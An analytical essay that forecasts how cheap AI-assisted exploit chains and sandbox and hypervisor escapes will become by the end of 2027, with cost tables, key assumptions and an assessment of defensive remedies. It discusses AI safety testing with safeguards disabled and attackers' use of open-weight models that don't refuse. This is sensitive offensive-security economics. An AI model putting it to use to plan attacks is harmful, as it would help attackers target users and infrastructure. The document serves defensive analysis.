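METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models. If that rate continues, the horizon will be about 350 hours at the end of 2027, or nearly nine working weeks.

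XBOW estimates that building a Chrome chain without AI takes 24 to 36 person-months, or about 4,000 to 6,000 hours. On METR's trend, models would not reach a time horizon of 4,000 hours until early 2029, yet they were already helping to build such chains in 2026. People had split the work into smaller tasks, and agents could try each one many times because an exploit either works or doesn't. The time horizon therefore predicts how much human direction a chain will need better than it predicts when chains will become affordable.

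Two critics disagree about how reliable the trend is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, an error of about four months at the current pace. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) objects that extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. This objection is serious for messy research projects but matters less for exploits, which have a clear goal and are easy to check, though choosing a target and joining the parts are messier.

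Progress could also speed up further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' attack skills directly. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-defended network with no deliberately planted way in. Both GPT-6 models got through in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the model XBOW had used on Chrome, never did. AISI turned off the models' safeguards, and breaking into a network isn't the same as escaping a sandbox, but four months after the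 $40,000 chain, the public model behind it was clearly no longer near the limit of what models could do.

Attackers who want no safeguards can use open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI found that recent ones matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best models that run on a home computer's graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less on general benchmarks.

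### Official forecasts and recorded attacks

Government forecasts predict attacks, not their cost. In November 2026, *Cyber chief* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that AI-powered attacks would hit the country's critical infrastructure within two years. The NCSC's annual report calls it "highly likely" that AI will make hostile actors more efficient and let them work at a larger scale, including when they exploit flaws, according to Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks*. Both forecasts could come true without any sandbox escapes, since many attackers get in with stolen passwords.

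Evidence on whether real attacks are increasing is mixed. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 177 published cases of AI-assisted attacks between January and mid-November 2026, compared with 80 in all of 2025. AI did some of the attack work itself in 79 of the 177, up from 13 of the 80. These counts include only attacks that someone noticed and wrote up. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* found no detectable increase between polls in June and September in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident.

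A public poll would probably not detect that sandbox escapes had become cheaper, because attackers have mostly used full chains against a few valuable targets, such as journalists and officials. If chains became cheap enough to use on ordinary people, a poll should eventually detect the change.

### Anthropic's forecast from May

On 22 May 2026, Cheng and colleagues forecast that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available in six to twelve months, between late November 2026 and late May 2027. By early December 2026, the forecast had largely come true, partly ahead of schedule.

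GPT-5.6 Sol was available to the public and helped build a full Chrome chain less than three months after the forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* puts it in the "High" category for cybersecurity, so OpenAI released it with safeguards. If a model with safeguards counts as widely available, progress was faster than forecast.

If only models without effective safeguards count, the forecast was about right. In November, the Chinese security model MopMonk-DS-1.0-Preview beat Mythos Preview's May score on ExploitGym, and the DeepSeek model it is based on came close without special training. Adding AISI's lag of four to seven months to Mythos Preview's April announcement gives a similar date, between August and November. One benchmark doesn't prove that these models could match Mythos Preview on a long chain, so this part of the forecast can be judged correct only tentatively.

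This is only one forecast, made by people who knew more than outsiders about what was coming, but it still expected too little. That is a reason to keep very low costs within the range for 2027.

### From $40,000 to $3,000

If the price of the computing behind XBOW's chain falls 13-fold in a year, the same work will cost

*$40,000 ÷ 13 ≈ $3,000*

in August 2027. At the slowest rate in Epoch AI's data, 4.7-fold, it would cost about $8,500, and at the fastest, 75-fold, about $530. By the end of 2027, nearly 17 months after XBOW finished, the 13-fold rate gives about $1,100.

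This is the cost of repeating the August work against the August version of Chrome, with nothing else changed. It excludes the researcher's six days of labour, worth $9,600 at $200 an hour. Including that labour, the cost of the whole chain would fall from about $50,000 to under $13,000, three quarters of it labour. After that, cheaper computing makes little difference unless people also spend less time on each chain.

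Each chain may well take less of a researcher's time. The QEMU test needed only a few hours of attention, and longer time horizons should let agents work for weeks without being redirected. If a chain took one day of a researcher's time in August 2027, it would cost about $4,700. But somebody still has to decide which results to trust, and that gets harder as agents produce more of them.

Defenders can push the cost back up, either with hard barriers, which add the cost of another flaw, or by removing flaws. If a search has to look through the same amount of code to find fewer usable flaws, each one costs more:

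*new search cost = old search cost × (usable flaws before ÷ usable flaws after) ÷ fall in price*

If software makers removed nine tenths of the flaws that an attacker could use, the search would cost ten times as much, and a 13-fold fall in price would then leave the cost only slightly below its old level. Software makers are removing many flaws. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 high and critical flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, 3.5 times the monthly record from before Mythos Preview. But nobody knows what share of the usable flaws this was. The flaws Anthropic reported in Chrome by October included 13 sandbox escapes, which suggests that many remained after months of searching.

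Restricting access to closed models has a limited effect. An attacker limited to open-weight models is four to seven months behind one with the best closed model. If prices fall 13-fold a year and the same lag applies to price, the first attacker pays about 2.4 to 4.5 times as much. That helps defenders, but better safeguards on closed models don't by themselves lengthen the delay.

Safeguards on closed models may also be becoming more selective. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, while Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as in the previous model. If the safeguards are as strong, defenders benefit most from the change. If some of the newly allowed requests also help attackers, the cost of an attack also falls.

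### Estimates for the end of 2027

The following estimates are judgements based on simple arithmetic. They assume a skilled attacker with a private copy of the target and a capable model that won't refuse. They include computing, labour at $200 an hour and failed attempts, but not the years the attacker spent learning. Each range is meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true cost.

| Attack | Cost in 2026 | Estimate for the end of 2027 | 80% range |
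|---|---|---|---|
| Browser: new full chain out of both sandboxes of an updated Chrome | About $100,000 if half of attempts succeed | $20,000 | $3,000 to $200,000 |
| Hypervisor: new escape from an updated QEMU machine | Unknown | $6,000 | $1,000 to $40,000 |
| Hypervisor: new escape from an updated minimal hypervisor such as Firecracker | Unknown | $50,000 | $5,000 to $500,000 |
| N-day chain through three layers that all lack fixes | About $6,000 in computing | $1,000 | $200 to $5,000 |

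On the trend alone, computing for the browser chain would cost $1,100. If defenders' searches leave only a fifth of today's usable flaws, that rises to $5,500. Assuming a person still spends three days on each attempt, labor adds $4,800. If half of all attempts succeed, each working chain would cost about $20,000. The upper end of the range assumes that prices fall slowly and flaws become much scarcer. The lower end assumes that flaws are as common as in 2026 and that a person spends only a day.

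The QEMU estimate starts with four new flaws at $1,300 each, the price OpenAI reported for Linux kernel exploits. Assuming the same scarcity and a 13-fold fall in price, computing costs $2,000. Half a day of labour adds $800, and a one-in-two success rate doubles the total to about $6,000. This estimate is weaker than the browser estimate because QEMU flaws may cost more or less than kernel flaws.

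The estimate for a minimal hypervisor is weaker still. It assumes that a new escape in 2026 would take three specialists one month, or about $100,000 of labour, and that AI saves three quarters of their time by the end of 2027. If half of attempts fail, a successful escape would then cost $50,000. The estimate doesn't apply to the largest cloud providers' private hypervisors, which outsiders can't copy.

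For the N-day chain, 18 months of falling prices cut the computing cost from $6,000 to about $130. Half a day of a person's time costs $800, so labour accounts for most of the roughly $1,000 total. The attacker can choose among many published fixes, so failure with any one of them matters little. Building an exploit of this kind will probably take less than a day once the fix appears.

| Assumption | Estimates it affects | Observation that would prove it wrong |
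|---|---|---|
| A fixed level of AI performance gets about 13 times cheaper each year | Browser, QEMU, N-day | Epoch AI's measure falls less than fivefold during 2027 |
| A fifth of today's usable flaws remain | Browser, QEMU | New models find no sandbox escape in several updated releases, or keep finding a dozen at a time |
| A person spends three days on each browser chain | Browser | Full logs show agents building chains from one instruction, or experts still spending weeks on each |
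| Half of serious attempts succeed | Browser, both hypervisor estimates | A team announces ten attempts in advance and succeeds in nearly all or nearly none |
| AI saves three quarters of specialists' time | Minimal hypervisor | One researcher escapes an updated Firecracker within two days, or well-funded teams with the best models spend months and fail |
| Attackers can get a capable model that won't refuse | All | AISI finds that open-weight models have fallen more than a year behind |
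| Some machines lack fixes for every layer at once | N-day | Surveys find that almost every machine installs each fix within hours |

These are costs, not prices. A chain that costs $20,000 to build could still sell for far more while few people build them.

### What each remedy restores

Faster updates restore the cost difference between an N-day chain and a chain of new flaws. On the estimates above, installing fixes in time raises the attacker's cost from $1,000 to $20,000. No other remedy gives an ordinary user as much protection for so little effort. However, updates can't raise the cost above that of finding new flaws, and they will be worth less if new flaws become cheap.

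Removing exposed code makes new flaws harder to find. In the browser estimate, halving the number of usable flaws within an attacker's reach would add $5,500 to the computing cost of each attempt and raise the cost of a working chain by about half. The benefit is larger if the removed code contained the cheapest way in and the next cheapest costs far more.

These two remedies are also the official advice. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) followed AISI's Zero Energy result on the same day. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises NCSC's advice to IT teams as exposing less to the internet and installing fixes within hours.

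If the extra flaw that a hard barrier requires costs a third as much as the browser chain, the barrier adds about $7,000, which would hardly deter a government or a spyware company. A redesign that rules out a whole approach helps defenders much more, because it also makes the attacker's spare exploits useless. Software makers have to do the redesign, but it protects every user who receives it.

Physical separation removes an attack route instead of making it more expensive. A company that rents a whole server doesn't share it with a stranger, so a stranger's hypervisor escape on another server doesn't reach its data directly. The attacker then has to come through the network or steal a password. Separation keeps its value when AI gets cheaper, as long as nobody reconnects the machines through a shared login or management system. It is also expensive, because the company pays for the whole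 server even when it is idle. It makes most sense for small amounts of very valuable data, such as the keys that protect everything else.

If defenders detect failed attempts, each unreliable stage again multiplies the attacker's cost, an effect that private practice removes. Suppose a finished $20,000 chain has three stages, each with a one-in-two chance of working on the real target, and any failure lets the defender capture the exploits and get the flaws fixed. The attacker succeeds one time in eight, so each success costs $160,000 on average. If every stage works 99% of the time, that falls to about $21,000, and models have already built very reliable exploits against software they could practise on. Detection is therefore most useful on systems that an attacker can't copy, such as a cloud provider's servers with private changes and monitoring.
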